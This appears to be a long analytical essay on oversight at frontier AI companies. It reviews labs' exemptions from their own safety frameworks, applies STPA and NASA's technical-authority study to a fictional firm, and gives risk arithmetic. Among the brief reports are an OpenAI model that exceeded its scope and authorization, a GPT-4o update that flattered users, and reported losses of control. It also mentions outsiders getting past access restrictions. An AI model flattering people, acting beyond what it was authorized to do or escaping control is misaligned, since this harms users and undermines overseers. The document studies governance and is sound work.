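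A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, which meets the limit. xAI may have made the model more honest, but a score so close to the limit is weak evidence. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance would typically move such a score by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. Outsiders also do not know how many versions xAI tested before it chose one to release.

Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google evaluates a model again when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." On 12 February 2026, it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, a large increase from the 45.1 percent Google had reported for the previous Deep Think in November. Gallagher compares the new score with 31.1 percent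 for Gemini 3 Pro without the mode, which is a less fair comparison.

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new safety report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

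The inference is plausible but unproven. If Google did run the further evaluations before launch, it kept its promise to evaluate, and the only complaint is that outsiders could not see the results for a week. But its two answers are hard to reconcile, because a company sure that the old evaluations covered the update would have had less reason to run new ones.

In these cases, OpenAI, xAI and Google each had a rule that seemed to apply to a new model, and each said the model was exempt because it lacked autonomy, wrote code or was only a mode of an older model. Each explanation may be correct, but the company that wanted to release the model also judged whether it was exempt. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released. These exemptions are a kind of waiver, but nobody records them as waivers, so a count of a company's waivers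 would miss them.

### Anthropic's changes and its own admissions

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its promise to pause. This broke no rule, so it was not a governance failure by the definition used here. But it removed a standard that outsiders could have used to judge later decisions.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gives the most informative account. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous delay while competitors continued, so everyone involved had a reason to hope for a low score. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, gave *TIME* a simpler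 reason, that Anthropic could not bind itself alone while rivals were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky's argument is worth taking seriously, because a severe penalty for bad news can corrupt the measurements. Testers may report a high score more honestly if they know it will no longer halt the company, but the score then has less effect on what the company does. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because their investors would not tolerate the expense.

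The test that Barkett and colleagues propose for telling learning from slipping standards gives a mixed result here. Kaplan's explanation and the looser wording both point to slipping standards, while Karnofsky's explanation describes something the company learned from using the policy. OpenAI had already moved in the same direction in April 2025, when it wrote into its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any adjustment and to keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

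Anthropic also has two frameworks. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the act, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In Gallagher's critical reading, the compliance document is much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. To learn what a company must do by law, a reader first needs to know which of its documents it wrote to comply.

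Some of the lapses at Anthropic are public only because the company disclosed them. In October 2024, after a year under its policy, it reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to its tests. It also said that standard techniques might have got slightly better performance out of its models in some evaluations. This lapse matters more than the other two, because a test that underestimates a model's abilities can wrongly place it below a threshold. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk, but outsiders could not check this.

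### Where oversight held or corrected itself

In April 2026, two months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model could find and exploit security flaws. It gave access to about a dozen founding partners, including Microsoft and Google, and then to about 40 more organizations, so they could fix their own software.

The stated danger was probably real. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, though it was unclear whether the ability to find them had improved. Withholding a finished model costs money but also advertises its power, so the decision does not prove that safety outweighed commerce. A group on the chat service Discord also got around the restriction, partly through a contractor's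 access. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with additional safeguards.

OpenAI has held models back too. *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the company paused work on Astra in August 2026 and moved it into isolated testing because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Later that month, it abandoned the release of a newer Astra model that "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization," according to *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026). The cancellation is good evidence that somebody at OpenAI can stop a launch, but it would be stronger if the company had said who made the decision and whether that person had set the bar before seeing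 the results.

In September, OpenAI also set up a procedure for disclosing incidents in which its models misbehave. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe the procedure in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI publishes the simplest cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those that involve other companies, take longer. An employee who wants to disclose a case and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

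The deadlines are an improvement, since the oldest of the six incidents OpenAI disclosed that day was about 11 months old. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told the reporters that models had advanced faster than the company expected, but also that it could improve some things internally. OpenAI said its security controls had been insufficient to catch the incidents. However, OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on, and appeals go no further than its own executives. The state's figure of more than 80 losses of control is also far higher than the six incidents OpenAI disclosed. The two figures may cover different things, and OpenAI could show whether they do by publishing its criteria and the number of cases on each track.

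### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can usually compare a company's rule with its release and read the company's reply, but they seldom learn who approved the release or what that person knew. Without this information, they cannot tell whether a breach of the rule resulted from capture, incentive pressure or an honest mistake.

Missing documents are also much easier to see than bad decisions. Any reader can notice that a system card has no risk tiers, but people outside OpenAI know that testers had doubts about GPT-4o only because the company said so. A public list of incidents will therefore overrepresent faults in paperwork relative to faults in judgment, and a company that publishes every document on time could look excellent while making poor decisions.

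Companies that disclose more of their lapses look worse. If two companies each have 20 lapses in a year, but one discloses 16 and the other discloses two, the first will appear to have the worse record. If journalists, customers and regulators judge companies only by the number of lapses disclosed, they give both companies a reason to disclose less. Whatever the merits of the suit, OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out has some force, because nobody has comparable figures for its rivals.

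*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the act is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, while companies design their own practices and the state checks their claims. So far, small watchdogs with no right to see internal records have done much of the public checking. The Midas Project looks for broken promises but does not publish a matching count of promises kept. Its findings therefore show that certain failures happen, but not how many releases avoid them.

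Cases of restraint have the opposite bias. Companies have good reason to announce that they held back a dangerous model, while a review that improves a safeguard before launch may never become public. The record is too uneven to rank the companies or to calculate how often their oversight fails, but an organization can use it to identify specific ways oversight can fail and check its own process for them.

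### The cases side by side

The table does not mark the companies' replies because they are on the public record. It also does not mark entries unknown outside the company.

| Case | What the rules required | What the company did | Who decided | How it came out | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Safeguards against misbehaviour by the model (alleged) | Released it without treating them as mandatory (admitted) | Safety Advisory Group confirmed low autonomy (reported); final approver unknown | No known harm or penalty | The wording was ambiguous and OpenAI complied |
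| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, June to September 2026 | Tiers in four categories (established); publication of the tiers (alleged) | Published ratings under another framework (established) | Unknown | No known penalty | OpenAI is confident that it complied |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, early GPT-4, 2022 | Approval by the joint safety board (reported) | Microsoft tested it in India without approval (admitted) | Unknown | Board approved the tests later (reported) | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it |
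| OpenAI, GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Review before launch, but no test for flattery (admitted) | Launched despite some testers' doubts (admitted) | OpenAI; individuals unknown | Withdrawal began within days (established) | The launch was the wrong call |
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | No deployment above 50 percent on MASK (established) | Released it at 71.9 percent (established) | Unknown | No known penalty | The limit did not apply to a coding model |
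| Google, Deep Think, February 2026 | New evaluation after a material improvement (established) | Relied publicly on older evaluations (admitted) | Unknown | New safety report a week later, for Gemini 3.1 Pro (established) | Further evaluations found the model safe |
| Anthropic, policy revision, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards fall short (established) | Removed the promise (established) | Anthropic; individuals unknown | A weaker standard for later decisions (established) | It could not bind itself alone |
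| Anthropic, late evaluations, disclosed October 2024 | Evaluations on a fixed schedule (established) | Finished one set three days late (admitted) | Unknown | Minimal risk (reported) | Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unclear from the public record | Restricted access (established) | Anthropic; individuals unknown | Some outsiders got in (reported) | The model's hacking ability was too great |
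| OpenAI, newer Astra model, September 2026 | Staying within scope and authorization (reported) | Abandoned the release (reported) | Unknown | The model stayed unreleased (reported) | It did not quite meet the bar |

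## Mapping a release decision and listing how it can fail

The public record shows how oversight has failed at other companies, but it leaves out failures that nobody has disclosed and those that haven't happened yet. To find these, a company has to go through its own process and ask how each decision could turn out badly. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for doing this, based on Nancy Leveson's theory, which treats accidents as failures of control. Engineers usually apply it to machines such as aircraft and cars, but in 2005 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) applied it to the technical authority that NASA had set up after losing *Columbia*.

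### The steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas (2018) wrote a handbook on using the method. The method also covers dangers that arise when every part works as intended. On car ferries in Washington State, for example, anti-theft devices once disabled rental cars because the cars were moving with their engines off, so nobody could drive them ashore.

The analyst begins with the *losses*, the outcomes that the people concerned are unwilling to accept, such as deaths, damage or a failed mission. A *hazard* is a condition of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside circumstances are bad enough. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, and the wind that might carry it to a town is an outside circumstance that the engineers cannot control. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than seven to ten hazards and leaving broken parts and human error out of the list,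 because naming one cause this early makes it easy to overlook others.

Next, the analyst draws a *control structure*, a diagram of who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. Instructions run down the page and feedback runs up. A downward arrow means only that someone can send an instruction, not that anyone will obey it. Some faults are obvious once the diagram is drawn, such as a manager who gives orders without the information needed to choose them, or two people who can give the same team conflicting orders.

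The analyst then takes each instruction and asks how it could lead to a hazard. STPA's term for an instruction that does so is an *unsafe control action*, and there are four kinds. The brakes of an aircraft provide an example of each:

- Nobody gives the instruction when it is needed, so the brakes stay off after landing.
- Someone gives it when it is dangerous, so the brakes come on during takeoff.
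- It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, so the brakes come on too long after touchdown.
- It ends too soon or lasts too long, so the brakes release before the aircraft has slowed down.

Leveson and Thomas say that an analyst can prove this list is complete. Each entry has to include the circumstances that make the instruction unsafe, since braking, for example, is necessary on landing but dangerous on takeoff. At this stage, the analyst ignores any safeguard that might catch the mistake, because the safeguard could fail too.

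The last step is to work backwards from each entry to its causes. The person giving the instruction may have had wrong, late or missing information, or may have misread good information. The decision rule may have been bad, or someone more senior may have given a dangerous order. The analyst also asks how a good instruction could have no effect, for example because it never arrived or somebody else overrode it.

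Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison so far, STPA has found all the causes that older methods found, and many others, in less time and for less money. But they teach and promote STPA, and the older methods were mainly for analysing equipment. The NASA study is better evidence of what STPA can find when it is used to analyse a committee.

### The analysis of NASA's technical authority

The Independent Technical Authority was a group of senior specialists, called technical warrant holders, to whom NASA's chief engineer delegated power over technical requirements. One, for example, was responsible for the shuttle's propulsion. Warrant holders could approve or refuse waivers. They did not report to the managers of the programs they checked, and their funding came from a separate pool. They relied on engineers around the agency, called trusted agents, to collect and analyse information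 for them.

NASA asked the MIT researchers to find ways of measuring whether the authority was working. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes their method. They worked mainly from NASA's plan for the authority, because the authority was too new to have much of a record.

They defined the hazard as "Poor engineering and management decision-making leading to an accident." This wording probably conflicts with the handbook that Leveson helped to write 13 years later, which warns against vague terms and against mixing hazards with their causes. But the definition was valuable because it made managers' decisions the danger under study. Engineers would normally start from a fire or an explosion and reach the managers later, if at all. AI safety frameworks have mostly not treated managers' decisions as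 a hazard.

The researchers derived four broad requirements from the hazard. Safety had to come first in technical decisions. Highly qualified experts had to make those decisions, with wide participation from staff. Good safety analyses had to be available throughout a system's life. Staff needed ways to raise concerns and have conflicts resolved. The researchers then checked who at NASA was responsible for each requirement, and found omissions, and duties that overlapped and could conflict.

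They identified four general ways in which the authority could fail:

1. It makes or approves an unsafe decision.
2. It forbids something safe, which holds back NASA's work and costs the authority support.
3. It takes so long that its decision has little effect, which also costs it support.
4. It makes a good decision that does not sufficiently change how NASA designs, builds or operates its spacecraft.

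Most people who worry about weak oversight think only of the first item. The researchers also counted excessive caution and delay as safety problems, because a safety body needs the cooperation of the people it checks. The last item covers cases where a review committee gives good advice and executives ignore it.

The researchers applied these four types to each responsibility in the structure. *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of the chief engineer's duty to maintain technical standards. Nobody might write the standards, or the standards might be inadequate. People might weaken them over the years under outside pressure, or fail to update them as conditions changed. An AI company could list the same four failures for whoever is responsible for its safety framework.

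The full list came to 250 risks. Most seemed important, so the researchers sorted them into immediate concerns, longer-term concerns, and matters that NASA's ordinary processes could handle.

### Two hundred simulated histories

The researchers used a computer model of the shuttle program to find out which risks most needed watching. Like their earlier model of *Columbia*, in which success led to cuts in safety work, it was a system dynamics model, which calculates how quantities raise or lower one another over time. Its nine linked parts included the launch rate, the age of the shuttles, the money for safety work and the authority itself.

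They ran the model 200 times, and each run covered 1,000 months, or about 83 years. In every run, they randomly changed the settings that described the authority, such as its resources, by up to 30 percent in either direction.

The authority succeeded in more than 75 percent of the runs. It quickly became effective and credible, declined slowly as people came to see safety as a solved problem, and then levelled off. Risk stayed low for decades. When the researchers added an accident late in these runs, the simulated NASA turned to the authority for solutions.

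In the remaining runs, the authority also did well at first but then collapsed. It had too few resources or too little support to keep its influence, and after a certain point its loss of credibility and the rising risk made each other worse. Accidents became frequent. NASA responded by spending more on safety analysis, but by then the authority had too little standing to make much use of it. Its overwhelmed staff issued many waivers to keep the shuttles flying.

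The authority looked effective at the start of both kinds of run, so a company should not conclude much from a new review committee's first few months.

The figure of 75 percent is a share of the model's runs, not an estimate of NASA's chance of success. The researchers chose the range of 30 percent, and a different range could have given a different share. They also assumed in the model that success breeds complacency, so the runs cannot be evidence that it does. They had based the original model on accident reports, books, interviews and Leveson's long association with NASA. If the model's assumptions are roughly right, the simulation shows that the same organization chart can produce either outcome, depending on fairly modest differences in staff, money and support.

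Leveson, Barrett and colleagues had already warned against relying on the chart in their report on the original model, *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* (2005). They argue that new structures and job descriptions may lower risk for a while, but that people will probably undo them if their values stay the same. They point out that the protections NASA adopted after *Challenger* had slowly worn away before *Columbia*.

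In a later model that the MIT team built for NASA's next generation of spacecraft, Dulac and colleagues found that very aggressive enforcement of deadlines changed the completion time by less than 2 percent but greatly reduced safety. In the model, deadline pressure exhausts the staff, who then make mistakes that somebody has to correct. An AI company whose executives believe that pressure saves several months could check that belief against the dates of its own past projects.

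### Which warning signs came early enough

A *leading indicator* is a measure that changes before risk has risen much, early enough for someone to act on it. The researchers looked for such measures in the unsuccessful runs.

The number of waivers was a disappointing warning sign because it rose clearly only once risk was already climbing fast. It was still a good record of trouble, and a company should keep counting its waivers, but it should not wait for the count to rise before worrying about risk.

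The number of problems under investigation responded sooner. At first the authority's staff could keep up by working faster. As more cases arrived, they cut corners, their fixes became less effective, and unsolved problems caused further incidents. Eventually they could not attend to every case in time. Dulac and colleagues suggested in 2005 that the number under investigation could serve as a leading indicator. However, their 2007 report shows it rising at the same time as risk, so it would give less warning than a leading indicator should. The number can also be low because staff have stopped telling the authority about problems.

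In the model, risk began to rise rapidly at about the point where the authority lost its effectiveness and credibility. Nobody can measure credibility directly, but engineers know which jobs their colleagues respect. If the best engineers stop applying to join a safety body, they may have noticed its decline before senior managers do. The researchers considered the authority's ability to keep recruiting the "best of the best" one of the most promising indicators, so they proposed tracking the quality of its staff, its turnover and its job applications.

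They also said someone would need to test these indicators on the real organization. Recruitment is a noisy measure, especially in AI, where rivals' salary offers can draw people away from a safety team that still has plenty of influence. Exit interviews would help to show whether people left for better pay or because the team lacked influence, and so would comparing the safety team's turnover with that of other teams in the same company.

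### Why the trusted agents were less independent

NASA had protected the warrant holders from budget and schedule pressure by giving them their own chain of command and funding. It had not done the same for the trusted agents, who also worked on the projects they reported on. The same agent might help a project meet its launch date and gather evidence about whether its hardware was safe. Even an agent without divided loyalties could become too busy to notice a problem.

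The warrant holders also depended on safety analyses by NASA staff and contractors outside the authority. In the model, the authority's performance depended heavily on the quality of those analyses. The warrant holders could therefore still approve something they were free to reject, because their evidence came from people under pressure.

Anyone assessing an AI company needs to ask whether the members of a review group report to the executive who wants the launch. The assessor also needs to ask who ran the tests whose results the group reads, who decided how long those tests could take, and who wrote the summary.

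### What became of the authority

NASA changed its technical authority before anyone could compare it with the simulation. Michael Griffin became the agency's administrator in April 2005. After that summer's shuttle flight, the first since *Columbia*, NASA began to replace the warrant holders and to exercise technical authority through its existing engineering departments, under the directors of its centers. When the MIT researchers reported on their study, they said their models needed updating to match the new structure.

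NASA's own auditors had doubts about both versions. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2005) summarizes an audit that found risks in the original plan but made no recommendation about it because NASA was about to review it. In November, the office's *NASA's Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2005) warned that an authority that relied on center directors for its independence might not be what the Columbia board had envisioned, and that it would work only if the directors kept strictly to their institutional duties and avoided the informal chains of command that had preceded the accident.

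The new arrangement was soon tested in 2006, when program managers decided to launch the shuttle mission STS-121 and the institutional side appealed because foam might break off the fuel tank. The appeal reached the administrator, who let the launch go ahead, and the crew returned safely. In NASA's *From the Administrator*, he wrote that the process had worked well, since top management ought to settle a disagreement of that size. The objection had reached the top of the agency, which the engineers' concerns about *Columbia* never did. But the administrator, who was also responsible for the agency's schedule, decided the matter alone, and the safe landing does not show that he was right.

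NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* lists three authorities under the later system, covering engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical matters. NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018) shows that they still existed in September 2018, when NASA approved changes to how it ran them. Their survival does not confirm the simulation's more hopeful runs, because the researchers simulated a different body. Even with these authorities in place, NASA's decision-making has drawn criticism. SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced* reports that an internal review and an advisory panel both faulted the agency's decisions on the 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner spacecraft, although it is unclear whether the technical authorities were involved.

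### Drawing the structure of an AI company

Tarnbrook is a fictional AI company with a process much like the one in OpenAI's 2025 policy. A test team measures what each new model can do. A review group reads the results and recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. An outside evaluator examines the models from inside the company under contract, as four organizations agreed to do for OpenAI in November 2026.

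Tarnbrook wants to avoid deaths and injuries, serious damage to other people's property and computer systems, and the loss of its own ability to keep working. An analyst could give it three hazards:

- **H1:** A model is in use, by customers or staff, with weaker safeguards than its abilities require.
- **H2:** The company is withholding a model that meets its standard.
- **H3:** The written framework allows more severe risk than the board has agreed to accept.

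The second is listed because, as the MIT researchers explained, the rest of the company will look for ways around the review group if it keeps blocking harmless models.

The control structure fits in a table:

| Who instructs | Whom | What they can order | What information comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Chief executive | Reverse a release; dismiss the chief executive | A quarterly briefing from the chief executive |
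| Chief executive | Review group | Appoint its members; set the date of the review | A written recommendation |
| Chief executive | Test team | Set its budget, computing power and deadlines | Progress reports |
| Chief executive | Product engineers | Release or hold a model; waive a requirement | Launch reports and customer complaints |
| Chief executive | All staff | Follow an amended framework | Nothing regular |
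| Chief executive | Outside evaluator | Set the terms of access | A report to the review group |
| Review group | Test team | Run more tests | Test results |

Several weaknesses are already visible, and any of them could cause trouble even if everyone at Tarnbrook is honest and careful. The board learns about releases only from the person whose decisions it might need to reverse, and the outside evaluator has no way to reach the board. The chief executive sets both the testers' deadline and the date of the review. The review group never hears whether the safeguards it asked for are working.

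A real company's diagram would have more lines, and some would be stronger. OpenAI's board committee, for instance, can demand reports from leadership. The analyst should draw what people do, which may differ from the written policy. For their 2007 study, Dulac and colleagues interviewed 44 NASA employees, partly because much of what happens in an organization is unwritten. At an AI company, the analyst could ask people when they last received each kind of information, and from whom. If a board member cannot remember seeing a test result, the analyst should leave that arrow out.

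### Listing how four decisions can go wrong

Tarnbrook's chief executive can approve a model's release, hold it, waive a requirement, or amend the framework itself. In STPA, a decision can be unsafe in four ways. For each of the chief executive's decisions, the table gives one example of each way, with the circumstances and the hazard it leads to.

| Decision | Unsafe not to make it when ... | Unsafe to make it when ... | Wrong time or order | Ends too soon or lasts too long |
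|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a release | A safer version is ready to replace the one on sale (H1) | The model has crossed a danger threshold and lacks the required safeguards (H1) | The review group has not yet seen the final results (H1) | Approval stays in force after engineers give the model new tools (H1) |
| Hold a release | Tests are missing or inconclusive (H1) | The model meets the standard (H2) | Customers already have the model (H1) | The hold ends before anyone retests a repaired safeguard (H1) |
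| Waive a requirement | A slow procedure would delay an urgent security fix (H1) | The model needs the protection that the requirement provides (H1) | The team has already skipped the step (H1) | The waiver carries over to later releases (H1) |
| Amend the framework | New models have outgrown the tests it names (H3) | The change removes a protection and puts nothing in its place (H3) | The chief executive has seen a model's results and wants to release it (H3) | Not applicable |

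The last cell is empty because an amendment is a single act with no duration. If a bad amendment stays in force for years, the failure is that the chief executive has not amended the framework again, which belongs in the row's first cell. Leveson and Thomas allow empty cells but advise checking each one.

Some of these entries have already happened in some form. Lawrence Mulloy's waiver for *Challenger*'s booster joint carried over from flight to flight. OpenAI settled the meaning of an unclear sentence in its framework when it already knew which reading would let GPT-5.3-Codex go ahead. A company that worked only from famous accidents would probably miss the less familiar entries. For example, a seemingly cautious refusal to grant a waiver makes customers less safe if it keeps a known security flaw in a product for two more weeks.

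The table covers one person's decisions, and each cell could hold several entries. A full analysis would also cover how the board might fail to reverse a release, how the review group might fail to request another test, and how the test team might stop a test too early. The list would soon become as unwieldy as NASA's 250 risks, and it would reflect the views of whoever drew the structure. A chief executive who fills in the table is unlikely to think of every way a chief executive could go wrong, so someone who does not report to the chief executive should write the first draft.

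### Tracing a bad approval to its causes

In one entry, the chief executive approves a model that has crossed a danger threshold and lacks the required safeguards. The model might be able to break into well-defended computer networks, while the chief executive sincerely believes that it cannot. The analyst must explain how a reasonable person could come to believe this.

The test results might be wrong. The test team had nine days and needed three weeks, so it skipped the hardest exercises and the model looked weaker than it was. By setting that deadline, the chief executive had unknowingly made the evidence for the decision worse.

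The test results might be right but lose their uncertainty as they are reported to decision-makers. For example, the test team writes that it "could not rule out" that the model has crossed the threshold. The review group then writes in its one-page summary that there is "no evidence" that it has. Both statements are true, but a busy reader would take the summary to mean that the model is safe.

Important information might never reach the people making the decision. For example, the outside evaluator might see the model break into a practice network and report this to the review group, which regards the finding as preliminary and leaves it out of its recommendation. The evaluator has no way to report directly to the chief executive or the board, and its contract prevents it from publishing.

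The decision rule might be faulty. Tarnbrook's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model "has crossed" the threshold but does not mention inconclusive tests, so a chief executive who follows the text exactly can approve the release.

Pressure might also come from the board, which has tied the year's bonuses to a launch before the end of the quarter. The directors would never order anyone to release a dangerous model, but waiting for better evidence could cost people their bonuses.

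Replacing the chief executive with a more cautious person would partly address the pressure and the faulty rule. It would do little about the other three causes, because a cautious person reading the same summary would probably reach the same conclusion. The analyst can rewrite the entry as a requirement for Tarnbrook: the chief executive must not approve a release until tests have shown either that the model is below the threshold or that the required safeguards work. The existing framework lacks this requirement, and the company might not have noticed without working through the causes.

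### Tracing a waiver that never ended

In another entry, a waiver carries over to later releases. Tarnbrook's framework requires two teams to test separately whether users can get around a model's refusals. One spring, the second team is short of staff, so the chief executive waives its test for a single release. A year later, the company has released four more models with only one test each.

The simplest cause is that the waiver had no end date. The engineers who prepared the next release copied the previous checklist, in which the second test was already marked as waived.

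The review group might have assumed that the chief executive had renewed the waiver, while the chief executive might have assumed that the group would object if the test still mattered. Dulac and colleagues describe the same mistake in the contamination of Walkerton's drinking water, where two government ministries each believed the other had followed up earlier reports of poor water quality. They add that accidents are most likely where two or more people control the same thing.

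The feedback was also misleading. No customer reported a serious problem after the first release, so the second test came to seem unnecessary, which is how deviance becomes normal. And because the second team was no longer testing, it could not find the errors that would have shown why Tarnbrook needed it. Waiving the test had stopped Tarnbrook from collecting this evidence, whereas NASA's engineers, working under a hardware waiver, could still inspect the damaged seals after each flight.

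The analyst should also look at correct decisions that have no effect. Suppose the chief executive orders a hold on a dangerous model. The product engineers stop new customers from signing up, because that is what "hold" means in their software. But 300 employees and two business partners keep using the model, while every record shows that the company's oversight worked.

### Choosing what to watch

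Once Tarnbrook knows the causes, it can choose its own warning signs. Leveson and Thomas see little value in general indicators meant to suit every company, such as the number of minor incidents or the results of staff surveys. They recommend writing down the assumptions a particular design depends on and watching for signs that one of them is no longer true. RAND, a research organization, developed the idea in the late 1980s to help the US Army plan for an uncertain future.

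| What Tarnbrook's process assumes | Sign that this may be changing |
|---|---|
| The test team has time to finish | Fewer days between the final version of the model and the review, from one release to the next |
| Reviewers can look into every concern | More unanswered questions per reviewer |
| Able people want to join the review group | Fewer applications from senior engineers, or more resignations than in other teams |
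| Summaries match the full results | More corrections when someone compares the two |
| Waivers end on time | More waivers past their end date, though this will probably show late |

None of these signs has a record of predicting failures at an AI company, and some could mislead. For example, the time between the final model and the review might shrink because the test team has automated its work. Tarnbrook should therefore treat a change in any of them as a reason to investigate.

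Leveson and Thomas insist that detection alone achieves nothing, so Tarnbrook has to decide beforehand who will respond to each sign and what that person may do. For instance, if testing days fall below an agreed minimum, the head of testing could be allowed to postpone the review without asking the chief executive. Tarnbrook cannot watch for every failure equally closely, but STPA does not show how likely each one is.

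## Estimating how much governance failure adds to risk

A company that has listed its possible failures, as the fictional Tarnbrook did, still has to decide which of them deserve money and attention. For that it needs a rough idea of how much each one adds to the chance of harm. The basic calculation fits on one line:

P(harm) = P(harm | oversight works) × P(oversight works) + P(harm | oversight fails) × P(oversight fails)

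P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". Oversight fails here if the company's checks would let a serious problem through.

### Working through the formula

The figures in this example are invented. A company's model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing severe harm if oversight works and a 5 percent chance if it fails. If oversight has a 2 percent chance of failing, the total chance of severe harm is 0.001 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.2 percent. That is about twice what the company would report if it assumed its oversight would work. If oversight has a 10 percent chance of failing, the total rises to about 0.6 percent.

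In the 2 percent case, half the risk comes from the few releases where oversight fails. If engineers made the other releases ten times safer, the total risk would fall only from 0.2 to 0.11 percent. As a company's safeguards improve, a larger share of its remaining risk comes from the chance that somebody releases a model without them.

The 5 percent matters as much as the 2 percent. Many models approved by a failed review would do no severe harm, because they were not very dangerous or because something else prevented it. If failed oversight raised the risk only from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, even a 10 percent chance of failure would add 0.01 percentage points, and the company should spend its money elsewhere.

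Using averages can also understate the risk, because executives are likely to push hardest for the company's most powerful model, which could also do the most harm. A company might release nine minor updates, each with a 1 percent chance of failed oversight and a 1 percent chance of harm if it fails, and one major model with chances of 11 and 41 percent. The averages are still 2 and 5 percent, and multiplying them gives an added risk of 0.1 percent per release. Calculating the added risk of each release first and then averaging gives 0.46 percent. A company should therefore estimate the risk of a major release separately.

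### When one pressure disables every check

The chance that oversight fails depends on how many checks there are and what they have in common. In the example of the three signatures, a 5 percent chance of shared pressure raised the share of serious problems that get past every check from 0.1 to about 5.1 percent. The same arithmetic shows which improvements would help:

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Serious problems that get past every check |
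|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 0.1% |
| Three checks, with a 5% chance that one pressure disables them all | 5.1% |
| The same, plus a fourth check under the same pressure | 5.0% |
| The same three checks, each missing 5% instead of 10% | 5.0% |
| The same three checks, with the chance of the shared pressure halved | 2.6% |

With a 5.1 percent chance of failure, the formula gives a total risk of 0.35 percent, compared with about 0.1 percent if the checks were independent. Nearly all of the difference comes from the chance of the shared pressure, which is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Engineers in other fields have worked on estimates like this since the 1980s.

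### From managers' decisions to accidents

Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996), in *The SAM Framework*, set out a method called System-Action-Management. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, illustrates it with an oil tanker that loses power:

1. *System.* The analyst calculates the chance that the tanker loses power, drifts, hits a rock and spills oil. This includes the weather and anything else that could cause several failures at once.
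2. *Actions.* The analyst asks how people change those chances. Poor maintenance makes a loss of power more likely, and a skilled crew has a better chance of controlling the drift.
3. *Management.* The analyst asks which decisions lie behind those actions. A tight budget affects maintenance, and hiring affects the crew's skill.

The analyst works backwards from the accident so as to study only the management decisions that could affect it.

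For the third step, Murphy and Paté-Cornell offer four models of how people act. Three describe how a person forms an intention: by weighing the options rationally, by doing so within the limits of human reasoning, or by following a rule. The fourth describes whether the person manages to carry it out. The choice of model would matter when modeling an AI company's review group. A launch bonus might sway reviewers who weigh their options, while reviewers who follow rules need clear criteria, and those who cannot finish their work need more time.

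In *Patient risk in anesthesia*, Paté-Cornell, Murphy and colleagues (1996) applied this approach to healthy patients in modern hospitals. They began with seven events that can start an accident, such as a breathing tube coming loose. For each, they modelled in five-second steps how the patient declined while the anaesthetist tried to notice, diagnose and correct the problem. They then sorted anaesthetists into ten states, including problem-free, tired, poorly trained, and in training without enough supervision. Experts estimated how common each state was and how much it slowed the response or made a problem more likely to start. The researchers then estimated how new policies would change the share of operations in each state.

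The model put the risk of death or severe brain damage at about 7 in 100,000 operations. Trainees without enough supervision handled only 4 percent of operations, but the risk in those operations was 49 in 100,000, so they accounted for about 28 percent of the total risk. Closer supervision, which the experts thought would halve the number of such operations, would cut the total risk by 14 percent. Retesting every experienced anaesthetist every three years would cut it by 29 percent. Random drug tests would cut it by only 1 percent, although the researchers had initially considered drug and alcohol abuse a primary concern.

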